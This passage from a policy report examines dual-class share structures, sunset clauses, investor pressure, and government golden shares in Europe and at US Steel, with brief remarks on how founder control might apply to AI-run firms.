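The argument that secure votes encourage a founder's effort but also protect self-serving behaviour gives Kim and colleagues an explanation for the fading premium. In their model the founder takes private benefits, advantages that other shareholders do not share, such as perks or a favourite project that loses money. These grow with time, and the fraction of cash flow that the founder diverts after *t* years is

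*b*(*t*) = *φ*(1 − e^(−*τt*)),

where *φ* is the most the founder could ever take and *τ* is how quickly the founder becomes entrenched. The fraction starts at zero and rises towards *φ*. The extra effort comes at the beginning and raises cash flow for good.

Suppose secure voting control leads a founder to build a company with 20% more cash flow, but the fraction the founder diverts, *b*, rises from zero towards 25%, closing about a tenth of the remaining gap each year. Shareholders then receive 1.2 × (1 − *b*) dollars for every dollar paid to shareholders of an otherwise identical single-class company. They receive more until the founder diverts a sixth of the cash flow, which takes about 11 years. The share price loses its advantage sooner because buyers are paying for future dividends and can foresee the diversion. If investors require a return ten percentage points above the growth rate,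 the shares start 5% above the price of the single-class company's shares, fall below it after about four years, and eventually trade about 10% lower.

To test the theory, Kim and colleagues compared companies that changed their share structure with others that did not. In the year a company adopted two classes of shares, its Q rose by 0.21 relative to companies that kept one. The gain mostly lasted for five years and had disappeared by the tenth. Share price reactions to the announcements followed a similar pattern. Shares in companies that had been public for 12 years or less rose by an average of 2.9% relative to the market. For older companies, the average was 3.5 percentage points lower and slightly negative.

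They also looked for signs that private benefits grow as companies age. In companies where both classes trade, the price gap between high-vote and low-vote shares indicates what control is worth. Following the same companies over time, they found that this gap was nearly ten percentage points wider in the oldest quarter of company ages than in the youngest. When sales were weak, mature dual-class companies were less responsive to their opportunities when investing than mature single-class companies were. Young companies showed no such difference. This fits the idea that founders protect what they have built, though patience could also explain a reluctance to cut investment.

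In this theory, investors accept the founder's private benefits because they get the founder's effort in return. If AI systems do most of the work, the people who hold the special votes contribute less effort but can still divert money. Investors might then discount the shares of a human-controlled firm from the start, unless they valued human oversight in itself.

### Cause or selection?

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because companies choose their share structures. If special votes go mostly to founders of promising companies, the shares will be expensive at the listing and lose their premium as the companies fulfill their promise or fall short, even if the votes caused neither the high price nor the later decline.

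Matching similar companies removes some of this problem. In Cremers and colleagues' full sample, dual-class companies had a slightly lower average Q than single-class ones even in the listing year, 3.12 against 3.22. The premium appeared only when the researchers compared companies of similar size, industry and time since listing, or adjusted for such differences statistically. But researchers can match companies only on what they can measure, and a founder's talent or the excitement around a listing is hard to measure. The matched companies had similar sales growth in their first three years, about 42% a year for the dual-class group and 40% for the others. This is evidence against the idea that the dual-class companies just had better prospects, though investors at a listing are often paying for growth much further ahead. Cremers and colleagues say they cannot rule out selection or early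 overvaluation.

The matched sample also leaves out 132 dual-class companies for which the researchers found no suitable partner, mainly because single-class companies of similar size were scarce. The results may therefore be least informative about the largest companies, where founder control matters most to the public. More than half of the matched companies had left the sample by the eighth year-end, so the later averages describe only the companies that remained.

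Kim and colleagues get closer to cause and effect by comparing each company with its own past. Before companies changed their share structure, their Q and patents followed much the same trend as those of companies that did not change. Kim and colleagues also use the model to test for selection. If selection alone produced the fading premium, the model predicts that founders with special votes would put in less effort and take fewer private benefits than other founders. The evidence on patents, investment and share prices suggests the opposite. That is a fair argument against selection as the model describes it. But a founder might change the share structure because they expect a burst of inventions, and earlier trends would not reveal that.

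A stock exchange rule provides one more test. From 1926 the New York Stock Exchange refused, with a few exceptions, to list companies whose shares had unequal votes, while its American rivals were more lenient. When the threat of hostile takeovers grew in the early 1980s, companies on the other exchanges could protect themselves with a second share class. Kim and colleagues matched 22 companies that did so before the New York exchange relaxed its rule in 1986 with similar companies listed in New York. Between five and 11 quarters after the change, the Q of the companies with two classes had risen by about 0.28 relative to that of the others.

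If the New York companies would have made the same change when allowed to, the rule cost their shareholders that gain. But the 22 companies chose to switch, and some New York companies might not have wanted to. The test also ends after less than three years, long before the gain would have faded in the larger sample. The test suggests a ban can be costly at first, but it cannot show whether a ban would have been worthwhile after ten years.

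### What happened to share prices when control ended

If special votes become harmful with age, giving them up should raise a company's value. Studies of unification disagree about whether it does.

| Study | Unifications | Reaction to the announcement | Later change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dittmann and Ulbricht | 32 in Germany | Company value up 4% | Not the focus of the study |
| Howell | 95 in the US | Company value up about 3.6% where no other news interfered | No significant change in Q |
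| Lauterbach and Pajuste | 121 in seven European countries | Not the focus of the study | Q up about 0.16 after three years |
| Kim and colleagues | 224 in the US, 61 for announcements | 5.2 points better for older companies than for young ones | Q falls, then recovers after about five years |

Share prices mostly react favourably at first when companies unify their share classes. In Germany, non-voting shares rose by 10%, which makes sense because they gained votes. Voting shares also rose, by about 3%, although their holders lost an advantage. Earlier studies of British and Swiss unifications found no significant effect on company value. Dittmann and Ulbricht attribute this to the British study's use of monthly prices and to Swiss investors having largely expected the changes. Because the controlling shareholders in all these cases agreed to unify, the results do not show what would happen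 at companies whose founders refuse, where the private benefits of control may well be larger.

The longer-term results conflict more sharply. Lauterbach and Pajuste argue that the European average combines two kinds of company. If the controlling shareholder kept all their shares in the year of the unification and the year after, Q rose by about 0.29 relative to companies that did not unify, and the gain lasted. At companies where the controlling shareholder sold shares, Q jumped early but then lost almost all of that gain. Lauterbach and Pajuste suspect that some of these shareholders used the excitement over better governance to sell at inflated prices. When they compared each company with one that had been similarly likely to unify, the gain remained for companies whose controlling shareholder kept their shares, but the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

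Kim and colleagues attribute the early fall in Q at American companies to the loss of the founder's effort, because patents also declined after unification and stayed lower. Company age may partly explain why the European results differ. Most American companies that unified by choice did so four to six years after listing, when investors on average still paid a premium for founder control or had only just stopped. Lauterbach and Pajuste describe unification mainly as a remedy for mature companies. If the European companies were older, they had less founder effort to lose and more private benefits of control to eliminate.

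## Do sunset clauses and investor pressure end founder control?

Founders who control their companies seldom give up their special voting rights unprompted, so investors have pushed for sunset clauses, which specify in advance when those rights end. Most American companies with unequal voting rights now have a sunset clause, but few of these clauses set a fixed date, and shareholders can vote to postpone that date. Investors have also tried to limit founder control through shareholder proposals and stock indices, with little success, partly because exchanges and American states compete to attract founders.

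### Dates, floors and departures

A fixed-date clause converts the high-vote shares a set number of years after the listing, regardless of how the company is performing. An ownership floor converts them when the founder's holding, or the whole high-vote class, falls below a certain size. Other clauses convert them when the founder dies, becomes incapacitated or leaves the company.

*Dual Class* (Jenkins, 2025) quotes a count by Minerva Analytics, which advises investors on how to vote. Of 259 American companies with unequal votes, almost four-fifths have at least one sunset clause, and 120 have a floor. The total given for fixed dates is 24, but the breakdown in the same passage (six with a limit of seven years or less, 28 with eight to 50 years) adds up to 34. Either way, about a tenth of the companies have a fixed date, and about 2% meet the seven-year limit that large investors ask for.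 Roughly 50 or more companies therefore rely only on other triggers, such as the founder's death or departure.

A floor on the number of high-vote shares often takes away less control than it seems to. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a clause that converted its ten-vote shares into one-vote shares if their number fell below 10% of the number of one-vote shares. At 10%, the two classes cast equal numbers of votes, so the clause could never take a majority away from the high-vote holders. It could only take the influence they had left after losing their majority, but that influence is large. Someone who held all the high-vote shares and no others would drop from half of the votes to 9.1%, so a founder close to the floor has good reason to stop selling or to change the charter.

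Floors and transfer rules rarely unify a company's share classes, according to earlier work by Kim and colleagues. In Howell's older data, charter clauses ended the second share class at fewer than one company in 20. Fixed dates are harder to judge because most have not yet arrived. In *Extending Dual Class Stock*, Berger, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2023) describe them as only beginning to take effect.

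Sunset clauses are also one of several limits on a founder. Petrucci (2025), in *The Contractual Limits of Control*, examined 325 charters and argues that critics exaggerate the dangers of founder control by looking at one clause at a time. A charter may also give low-vote shareholders a separate vote on some decisions, or promise both classes the same price in a sale. But founders can also hold control rights outside the charter. Petrucci cites research finding that over a quarter of dual-class companies give insiders such rights by contract, on top of their high-vote shares. Converting the shares would not necessarily end the contract.

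### Many founders leave the job first

Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, followed 79 venture-backed dual-class companies, which listed with high-vote shares between 2002 and 2020, and 158 similar single-class companies. Half of the dual-class chief executives left within 5.6 years of the listing, compared with 4.4 years at the other companies. Takeovers explain the difference, because sales and similar transactions ended the chief executive's tenure at 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the others, while rates of ordinary resignation and dismissal were almost identical. Chief executives with high-vote shares were about as likely as others to leave because of poor results.

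A seven-year sunset would therefore take effect after the typical founder had already left the top job. But this is weak evidence about founders with a firm majority, because only 11 of the 79 chief executives had most of the votes when their company listed. On average, the chief executives held about 26% of the votes, less than venture capital funds held together.

Founders can also keep their votes after stepping down as chief executive. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, the two founders together held about 48% of the votes after the 2019 listing. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large American investors, warned that they would govern "as supreme monarchs in perpetuity". One of them, Logan Green, gave up the chief executive role four years later but became chair of the board. By then, each founder's voting power had fallen by only about ten percentage points.

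A sunset clause triggered by the founder's departure would close this gap, but only if everyone can tell when the founder has left. In an AI-run firm, a founder could keep an executive title for decades while doing very little work, so the charter would have to define what counts as staying.

### How The Trade Desk kept moving the date

A charter is a contract among shareholders, who can amend it, and The Trade Desk has postponed its sunset twice. In 2020 its founder, Jeff Green, held about 98% of the high-vote shares and 55% of all votes. Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge* recounts that Green had been selling high-vote shares and that the company was approaching the floor that would trigger the sunset.

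Delaware law treats an extension as a deal between a controlling shareholder and the company, so a court can examine whether it is fair. The court defers to the company if an independent committee negotiated the deal and a majority of the unconflicted shareholders approved it. The Trade Desk followed this procedure. Its committee agreed to drop the floor and in return got a fixed end date five years away and some other governance changes. Shareholders approved the package in December 2020, and the court dismissed a challenge in 2022.

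The company then moved its legal home to Nevada in November 2024. A shareholder argued that the move needed the same supermajority as a charter amendment, but the Delaware court held that a simple majority was enough, according to Hogan Lovells' *Court of Chancery rules that supermajority voting provision did not apply*.

In August 2025, four months before the high-vote shares were due to convert, the company asked shareholders to postpone the date to December 2035. *Double Trouble* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that Green then had 48.4% of the votes and could cast them all on the question. If a simple majority was enough, Green needed only about 3% of the remaining votes. Even a two-thirds requirement would have meant winning about 35% of them, well below the majority of outside votes needed in 2020. The company also combined the extension with an unrelated change to its rules on jury trials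 in one resolution, so shareholders could not vote on the two separately. An analyst at Minerva warned that if the founder can help postpone the date, theקlause is a "sunset provision in name only".

The resolution passed. A similar resolution passed that summer at the British payments company Wise. It combined a ten-year extension with moving the company's main listing to the United States, although one of Wise's founders had publicly asked the company to separate the two questions.

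Berger and colleagues think extensions that need outside approval will usually fail, because many institutions oppose them as a matter of policy. They would prefer a charter that states from the start when an extension is allowed, for instance if the founder stays committed to the company or the company develops a certain technology. One of their examples is an AI company that does not want its technology to go to the highest bidder. Berger's law firm represented Green in the 2020 negotiations and the lawsuit, so the proposal comes from an interested party. The 2020 vote counts against their prediction, though outside shareholders were getting an end date they had not had before.

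### Are companies with sunsets worth more?

In *Riding off into the Sunset* (2022), Liang, Park and Zhang studied 2,061 companies in the American market between 1996 and 2019 and read their listing documents for sunset clauses. Dual-class companies with a sunset had higher market values after listing than both single-class companies and dual-class companies without one. For the first 12 years after listing, their shares also earned more than those of dual-class companies without sunsets. Clauses triggered by the founder's death, incapacity or departure were most strongly linked with value.

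Better companies might be more willing to accept a sunset, so Liang and colleagues used instrumental variables to account for this. An instrument is something that influences the choice of share structure but affects the company's value only through that choice. If the instrument pushes companies towards a certain structure and those companies are worth more, the structure is probably the reason.

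The study used two instrumental variables. For dual-class shares, it used survey scores of how hierarchical the culture is in the countries founders' ancestors came from, which it inferred from their surnames. Founders with roots in more hierarchical cultures were more likely to adopt dual-class shares. For sunset clauses, it used the company's lawyers, because Silicon Valley law firms tend to write sunsets into charters more often than other firms do. With these instruments, dual-class shares and sunset clauses were still associated with higher value, and each type of sunset had a positive effect.

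The second instrument seems doubtful. Silicon Valley law firms have local clients, who may have better technology, investors or connections than companies that hire lawyers in New York. Matching by industry removes only part of that difference. Surnames are an imprecise guide to a founder's upbringing and may also be related to education or access to capital. The results are encouraging for sunsets but not conclusive.

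Sunsets may also make companies more cautious. Dual-class companies produced more patents than single-class ones, but those with sunsets produced lower-quality patents that explored less new ground. Chief executives at the companies with sunsets had pay that depended more on the share price and less on how much it fluctuated, which gives them less reason to take risks.

Kim and colleagues are more sceptical. Companies without a sunset clause lost value for some years after merging their share classes, while the value of companies with one did not change noticeably. Kim and colleagues suggest that founders who expect to lose control put in less effort from the start, so the company loses less when their control ends. Another explanation is that investors expected the change and had already priced it in.

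Their model can show how large the cost might be. Let *β* be the part of a company's present value that the founder will eventually divert. Relative to a similar single-class company, the share price at the start is

(1 + *cβ*)(1 − *β*),

where the first bracket is the founder's extra effort and the second is what remains for shareholders. The number *c* measures how strongly the prospect of private benefits motivates the founder. In the earlier example, permanent control raised cash flow by 20%, and the founder diverted an eighth of the company's value, which implies that *c* is 1.6. A seven-year sunset would cut the diverted part from 12.5% to about 3%, but the extra effort would also fall, from 20% to about 5%. The shares would then start less than 2% above those of the single-class company, instead of 5%.

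With these numbers, a sunset could raise the starting price only if a founder with permanent control would divert more than about 19% of the company's value. A few years later, the founder's work is done and shareholders gain from ending control early. That may be why investors accept special votes when a company lists and later campaign against them. The calculation assumes that private benefits motivate the founder, which fits some founders badly.

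### The seven-year campaign

The Council of Institutional Investors prefers one vote per share but accepts unequal votes for up to seven years after a listing. In 2018 it asked the New York Stock Exchange to require a seven-year sunset at newly listed companies. In 2021 it sent the Senate Banking Committee a draft law that would require sunsets at companies on the main exchanges (Maine, 2021, *CII urges senators to sunset dual-class stock provisions, require diversity disclosure*). American companies still have no such obligation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, had earlier tried to restrict unequal votes, but a federal appeals court struck down its rule in 1990 for exceeding the agency's authority.

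The Council and several pension funds then formed the Investor Coalition for Equal Votes in 2022, and by 2025 investors with $4 trillion backed it. The coalition asks for either a seven-year limit or a vote at least every seven years in which each share class must separately approve an extension. The second option would have prevented a founder's high-vote shares from deciding the outcome at The Trade Desk. ISS, which advises large investors, also recommends voting against directors at most dual-class companies that have no sunset within seven years.

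Shareholders have also pressed companies directly. Kim and colleagues found that proposals to end dual-class shares nearly tripled in 2021 to 2023 compared with the annual average of the previous decade. Minerva Analytics' *The Dual-Class Debate* (2025) reports that such proposals have consistently failed, including at Alphabet, Meta and UPS in 2025.

Proposals to abolish high-vote shares fail because those shares count in the vote. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a proposal, it gets only 40% even when every other shareholder supports it. A proposal that gets 30% has the support of three-quarters of the outside votes, but the company can report that shareholders rejected it by more than two to one. Even a proposal that won a majority would often be only advisory. Advice to vote against directors can embarrass a controlled board but cannot remove it, because the high-vote shares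 also count in ordinary director elections.

### Index rules

Stock indices seemed to give investors a stronger way to put pressure on companies. An index fund buys whatever is in its index, so companies left out lose a large group of automatic buyers. After Snap sold only non-voting shares to the public in 2017, the Council and others lobbied the index providers to exclude such shares. FTSE Russell announced restrictions in July, and S&P Dow Jones Indices followed within days. Simpson Thacher's *S&P Dow Jones Reverses Course on Index Eligibility for Multiple Share Class* (2023) explains that S&P stopped admitting companies with several share classes to the S&P Composite 1500, which includes the S&P 500. Companies already in the index could stay.

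The exclusion put no pressure on controlled companies already in the index, and it did not stop new ones from choosing special shares, even in 2021, a busy year for listings. The index also represented the market less well as it left out more large companies, including Blackstone, an investment firm worth about $100 billion.

S&P ended the exclusion in April 2023. It said the rule "no longer served the index family's objective", a rationale the Council called "opaque", according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Investors disappointed by S&P about-face*.

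By 2026 the largest companies going public had considerable bargaining power. According to Adams and Ferreira, SpaceX raised more than $85 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion when it listed on Nasdaq in June. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* expected the listing to show how new rules on index inclusion work in practice. The sooner an index admits a company of this size, the sooner funds that track it must buy the shares, whatever votes they carry. Managers of these funds who object to a founder's control can vote against the founder, but they must still hold the shares.

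### Exchanges and states compete for founders

Hong Kong lost a very large listing in 2014, when the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which had complained about the exchange's rule of one vote per share, listed in New York instead. Hong Kong changed the rule in 2018, and the phone maker Xiaomi became the first company to list there with unequal votes. Alibaba added a Hong Kong listing the next year. Singapore also allowed dual-class listings in 2018, London opened its top market tier to them in 2021, and the European Union passed a directive on multiple-vote shares in 2024. Britain then weakened its requirement for fixed-date sunsets, over the objections of seven pension funds.

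This competition has not removed every limit. Hong Kong requires a clause that ends special votes if the founder becomes incapacitated. In a later abstract, *Riding off into the Sunset* concludes from an event study of the Hong Kong reform that dual-class shares with a sunset created the most value for investors. Japan and India also require sunsets, while Australia and Colombia ban unequal votes. An exchange can evidently attract founders without giving them permanent control, though a company that dislikes the terms can list elsewhere, as Wise decided to do.

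American states compete in a similar way because a company can choose its legal home regardless of where it operates. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), written for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, calls this a race to the bottom. In 2024 Delaware let companies give chosen investors special rights over the board by contract. In 2025 it loosened its rules on conflicts of interest after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies away. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz moved to Nevada anyway and encouraged others to follow. Texas lets companies limit the right to sue insiders to shareholders with large stakes.

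Renta opposes these changes, and some companies may move for other reasons, such as lower costs or more predictable courts. But the changes matter because lawsuits have been one of the few ways outside shareholders could affect founder control. Facebook dropped its non-voting shares when it faced a lawsuit, and the threat of judicial review gave The Trade Desk's outside shareholders a say in 2020. States that make such suits harder weaken that protection, even though shareholders' voting rights stay the same.

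### Should founder control ever be permanent?

Bebchuk and Kastiel argued in 2017 that permanent special voting rights are indefensible even for a brilliant founder. A young founder could keep control for half a century, even as their talent fades, the industry changes and their stake in the company shrinks. According to Cremers and colleagues, Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that public shareholders vote after a set number of years on whether to keep the arrangement. If they voted against it, all shares would get equal votes. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, made a political version of the argument, comparing permanent control to royalty.

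Some critics of fixed end dates for founder control still want to limit that control. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon prefer clauses triggered by events, because no single number of years suits every company. A known end date may also tempt a founder to take what they can from the company before it arrives.

The R Street Institute's *The Demonization of Dual Class Shares* goes further and rejects compulsory sunsets. Its main argument, taken from the legal scholar Daniel Fischel, is that investors know what they are buying. If weak votes make shares less valuable, investors pay less for them at the listing, and the founder bears the cost. It also calls the seven-year limit arbitrary and says pension funds oppose dual-class shares because controlled companies can resist their demands.

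The argument about price is sound for investors who choose to buy at the listing. It is weaker for index funds, which cannot refuse to buy, and it does not cover changes made after the listing. Investors who paid more for shares because the founder's control had an end date lose part of what they paid for if the founder's votes later help postpone that date. The argument also leaves out people who own no shares, such as workers, customers or citizens affected by a powerful company. The vote Bebchuk and Kastiel propose would not help them much, since it moves power from one group of investors to another.

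Compulsory limits might also lead founders who cannot keep control to sell less stock to the public or stay private. Adams and Ferreira cite an argument by Adi Libson and Sharon Hannes that this kind of substitution has already happened. Large investors pressed established companies to give up older takeover defences, such as rules that let shareholders replace only part of the board each year. Founders of new companies responded by writing stronger protection into their charters before listing, when outside shareholders could not vote against it. If Libson and Hannes are right, investor pressure helped cause the rise in dual-class shares.

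### Which pressures worked

Investors have had most influence before a company lists, when it still needs their money. Berger and colleagues attribute the growing use of sunset clauses to investors' demands. But founders mainly conceded clauses triggered by ownership floors or events, and rarely the seven-year date that investors wanted. Investors bought the shares anyway. After a listing, outside shareholders gained most where the law required a founder to obtain their separate approval. The Trade Desk's fixed date came from such a negotiation, but it was later extended, which shows how easily a concession can be lost once the founder's own votes count again. Shareholder proposals and votes against directors have not ended control at companies where one person has a majority of the votes. S&P dropped its exclusion after less than six years, while founders kept their special shares.

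## What happened to the golden shares that governments kept?

Governments that sold state companies in the 1980s and 1990s often kept a golden share, which carries vetoes or appointment rights but little or no equity. These shares have not lasted as well as founders' high-vote shares. Some expired on a set date, and the European Union's highest court ruled against almost all of those it examined. Governments gave them up most readily where a regulator or an investment law protected the same interest. Golden shares have since reappeared in the United States, China and Australia. In 2026 there were also several proposals for the American government to own part of the leading AI companies, but these were mostly about sharing profits, which brings much less control than a veto.

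### How a golden share works

Margaret Thatcher's government introduced golden shares in Britain in the 1980s, when it sold utilities, telecommunications and defence companies to private investors. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, describes how the practice then spread to France, Italy, Spain and other European countries.

A golden share can carry a cap on what anyone else may own, a list of decisions that need the government's consent, or a right to appoint directors, and many carry more than one of these. The British version relied mainly on the cap. The company's articles, the British equivalent of a charter, usually barred any investor or group of investors from holding 15% or more of the votes. Shareholders can normally vote to change the articles, so they could have removed the cap when an attractive bidder appeared.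 The golden share prevented this because its holder, the government, had to consent to any change in the cap (Bortolotti and Faccio 2004, *Government Control of Privatized Firms*). The share let the government attend and speak at shareholder meetings but not vote.

Suppose a foreign company offers a high price and the holders of 95% of the shares want to accept. The bidder cannot reach 15% unless the cap on shareholdings is removed, which requires the government's consent. The government's single share carries no vote, but it lets the government block the takeover even if every other shareholder supports it. The share gives the government no say over the company's prices, hiring or strategy.

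French golden shares gave the government more control over company decisions. A minister had to approve any holding above 10% in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, and a government representative on its board could block the sale of certain strategic assets. At Thomson-CSF, a defence electronics company, the government's representative could veto any board resolution. Bortolotti and Faccio found that some Turkish golden shares involved the government in everyday management.

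A government may not need a golden share to hold these rights. *One share, one vote* (2005), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, points out that a law can grant them directly, as a German law did at Volkswagen.

Issuing new shares does not weaken a veto, so a golden share is safer from dilution than a founder's high-vote stock. But a founder with a majority of the votes can replace the board and change the company's direction, while a government with a veto can only block the decisions on its list. The golden share also gives the government votes or vetoes without any equity, which is the widest possible gap between control and financial stake. Bebchuk and Kastiel worried about founders who bear 3% of the cost of their mistakes. A government with a golden share and no other stake bears none of that cost as an investor, though it may lose tax revenue or elections.

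### When the British caps expired

The clearest evidence that golden shares worked is what happened when they ended. Until March 1995 the British government held golden shares in the 12 regional electricity companies of England and Wales. These shares capped any one holder at 15% of the votes. According to Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), other companies bought or merged with all but one of the 12 within two years after the caps ended. Most of the buyers were foreign. In the water industry, where similar golden shares ended that year, the first bid for a large company came two months later.

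The cap had evidently blocked buyers who were ready to pay. It had also cost shareholders money, since bidders usually offer well above the market price. Oxera cites research in which the shares of European takeover targets rose by 9% on average when the bid became public. After the British caps ended, share prices also rose at electricity and water companies that had not yet received a bid.

It is much less clear whether the companies were run better without golden shares. Oxera compared six European companies that had golden shares, or similar rights, with foreign companies that did not. Some did worse than their counterparts, but others did better on some financial measures, and Oxera called the results inconclusive. The European Commission paid for the report while it was suing several governments over golden shares, so it had an interest in the answer, but Oxera reported the weak results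 along with the strong ones. An earlier study of 99 privatised companies, by Anthony Boardman and Claude Laurin, found that golden shares went with weaker long-run share prices.

### How much control governments kept

Bortolotti and Faccio traced the ownership of 141 companies that governments in developed countries had sold, at least in part, before 1997. They counted a government as still in control if it was the largest shareholder, with at least 10% of the votes, or if it had a golden share. By this test, governments controlled 92 of the companies (65.2%) at the end of 1996 and 88 (62.4%) at the end of 2000. The decline came during what the researchers call the largest privatisation wave in history.

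Governments kept control in different ways depending on their legal tradition. In common-law countries such as Britain and Australia, the government was the largest shareholder in only 4.6% of the companies but had a golden share in 86.5%. In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, the government was the largest shareholder in 48.5% and had a golden share in 49.2%.

Large government holdings were often hard to see because governments held them through other companies, in a chain of ownership called a pyramid. At the end of 1996 German public authorities directly held only 1.77% of the airline Lufthansa. A state development bank held another 37.45%, and the railway and the post office bank held small stakes. Bortolotti and Faccio put the government's total at 50.7%. They also found that in companies where a government was the largest shareholder in 2000, it held on average 37% of the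 votes directly and 52% with pyramids and similar devices included.

The 62.4% figure probably overstates governments' real influence. The Lufthansa total includes a 10% block owned by a holding company in which Bavaria had only a partial, indirect interest. The definition of a golden share is also broad, so a rule that the head office must stay in the country counts as much as a veto over every board decision. The researchers identified golden shares from the documents that companies issued when they were sold. One of their examples is Southern Electric, a regional electricity company whose golden share had ended in 1995, so the count may include some rights that had already lapsed.

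### The European court's rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union did more than any other body to end golden shares in Europe. The European Commission argued that golden shares broke the treaty rule on free movement of capital between member states, because investors will hesitate to buy into a company if a minister can block its plans. The Court agreed, and allowed an exception only if the special right served an overriding public interest, treated foreign and domestic investors alike, and went no further than necessary.

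| Date | Country | What the case concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Italy | Powers over ENI (energy) and Telecom Italia | Unlawful |
| 4 June 2002 | Portugal | Limits on large and foreign holdings | Unlawful |
| 4 June 2002 | France | Golden share in Elf Aquitaine | Unlawful |
| 4 June 2002 | Belgium | Golden shares in two gas and pipeline companies | Lawful |
| 13 May 2003 | Spain | Prior approval of mergers and break-ups | Unlawful |
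| 13 May 2003 | United Kingdom | Golden share in the airport operator BAA | Unlawful |
| 23 October 2007 | Germany | The Volkswagen law | Unlawful |
| 22 October 2013 | Germany | The amended Volkswagen law | Commission's case dismissed |

The European Court of Justice delivered three judgments on the same day in June 2002 that show which government veto powers it would accept. It rejected France's because the minister could refuse a large shareholder in advance, and investors could not tell from the rules on what grounds. It upheld Belgium's because it accepted that the country needed to protect its energy supply and because the veto was narrow and open to review. The Belgian minister could oppose only certain decisions, mainly about the gas network, had to act within a fixed time after the company had taken them, and had to give reasons that a court could review.

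Britain argued that its golden share in BAA was an ordinary arrangement under company law. The European Court of Justice rejected this and, according to its press release, did not go on to consider whether the share was justified. Britain gave up the BAA share in October 2003 and several others, including the one in National Grid, in May 2004.

Governments nearly always lost golden share cases. ECGI counts 18 rulings between 2000 and 2013 and only two arrangements that survived. *Free movement of capital and golden shares in Volkswagen* (2014) counts 15 cases and one government win, presumably because it defines a golden share case differently. But the rulings took years to have their effect. In a 2004 survey, the Commission still found special rights in 141 companies across the EU, even after many governments had begun to give them up.

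### How Lower Saxony kept its veto

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a government keeping special control rights. A German law of 1960 limited any shareholder to 20% of the votes and gave public authorities seats on the supervisory board, which oversees the executives. It also let anyone with 20% of the votes block major decisions. These decisions normally need a three-quarters majority in German companies, so blocking them takes more than 25%. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20%, so the law gave it a veto.

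The Court ruled against this combination in 2007, although the restrictions had not stopped any particular investor. Germany then removed the voting cap and the guaranteed seats but kept the 20% blocking right. The Commission sued again and lost in 2013, because the earlier judgment had objected to the cap and the blocking right together, and Germany had removed the cap.

Lower Saxony therefore still has its veto, but only while it owns a fifth of the votes. It would lose the veto if it sold part of its holding or failed to buy its share of a large new issue. A British minister could keep a veto with a single golden share.

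### Why some governments gave way

Benjamin Werner (2017) argues that governments obeyed the Court promptly if they had another legal instrument, which he calls a protective equivalent, to protect the same interest, and that those without one resisted for years. France could give up its share in Elf because it already had the power to screen foreign investment in energy. Britain could give up shares in water and electricity companies because regulators supervised both industries. Germany and Italy had no comparable substitute, and both resisted. Portugal and Greece eventually abolished their golden shares as a condition of the international rescue loans they received during the euro crisis.

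The explanation fits these cases well, but they are few, and other motives may have mattered. By the time of the French judgment in 2002, Elf had become part of a larger French oil company, so its golden share protected less than before. Volkswagen was a large employer whose workers and state government wanted to keep the law, which would have made any German government reluctant to give way.

If Werner is right, governments lost less influence than the decline of golden shares suggests, because they moved some of it from company articles into public law. By the end of 2024, according to ECGI, 24 of the 27 EU countries had laws for screening foreign investment, and in December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to require such laws in every member country. But screening only lets a government refuse a buyer. It gives the government no say in what existing owners do, and that say is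 the part of a golden share that would matter most in an AI-run firm.

### The American share in US Steel

The United States had little experience with golden shares until June 2025, when President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel for nearly $15 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase in January on national security grounds. Nippon won approval by promising about $11 billion of investment and giving the government a golden share with no end date. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, believe this is the first golden share that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has required.

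The share lets the government appoint one independent director. US Steel also needs the government's written consent to:

- cut the investment that Nippon promised;
- change its name, move its headquarters or move its legal home abroad;
- transfer production or jobs out of the country;
- make significant purchases of competing American businesses;
- take certain decisions about closing or idling its existing American plants, and about trade, labour and foreign supplies.

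The golden share in US Steel gives some of its powers to a named person. The Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) quotes charter wording that requires the consent of "Donald J. Trump" or his designee while he is president. At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. The White House replied that the share belongs to whoever is president, but the charter wording does not support that. The companies have not published the full agreement, so outsiders know about the vetoes mainly from summaries and securities filings.

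The government used its new power within three months. In early September 2025 US Steel told 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that production would stop in November, though it would keep paying them. *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) draws on the Wall Street Journal to report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the chief executive, refused to accept the plan and said that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days, apparently without further government action.

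The episode also shows how a veto holder learns of a decision it could veto. US Steel had told its workforce about the plan before the government intervened. It was only in November that Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, appointed a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, to the board and authorised an under secretary, William Kimmitt, to exercise the vetoes. A plant run by AI might have no workforce to tell, so a government would depend much more on its director and on any reports the company owed it.

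A year later, in the summer of 2026, the share was affecting wage talks between US Steel and the steelworkers' union, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law report. The veto on moving jobs abroad gave the union a protection it would otherwise have had to bargain for. But the share does not stop US Steel from moving work to non-union American plants, which was one of the union's main fears about the takeover. Labour experts also expected the company to be more cautious about raising pay, since it now needs permission to change its investment plans if business worsens.

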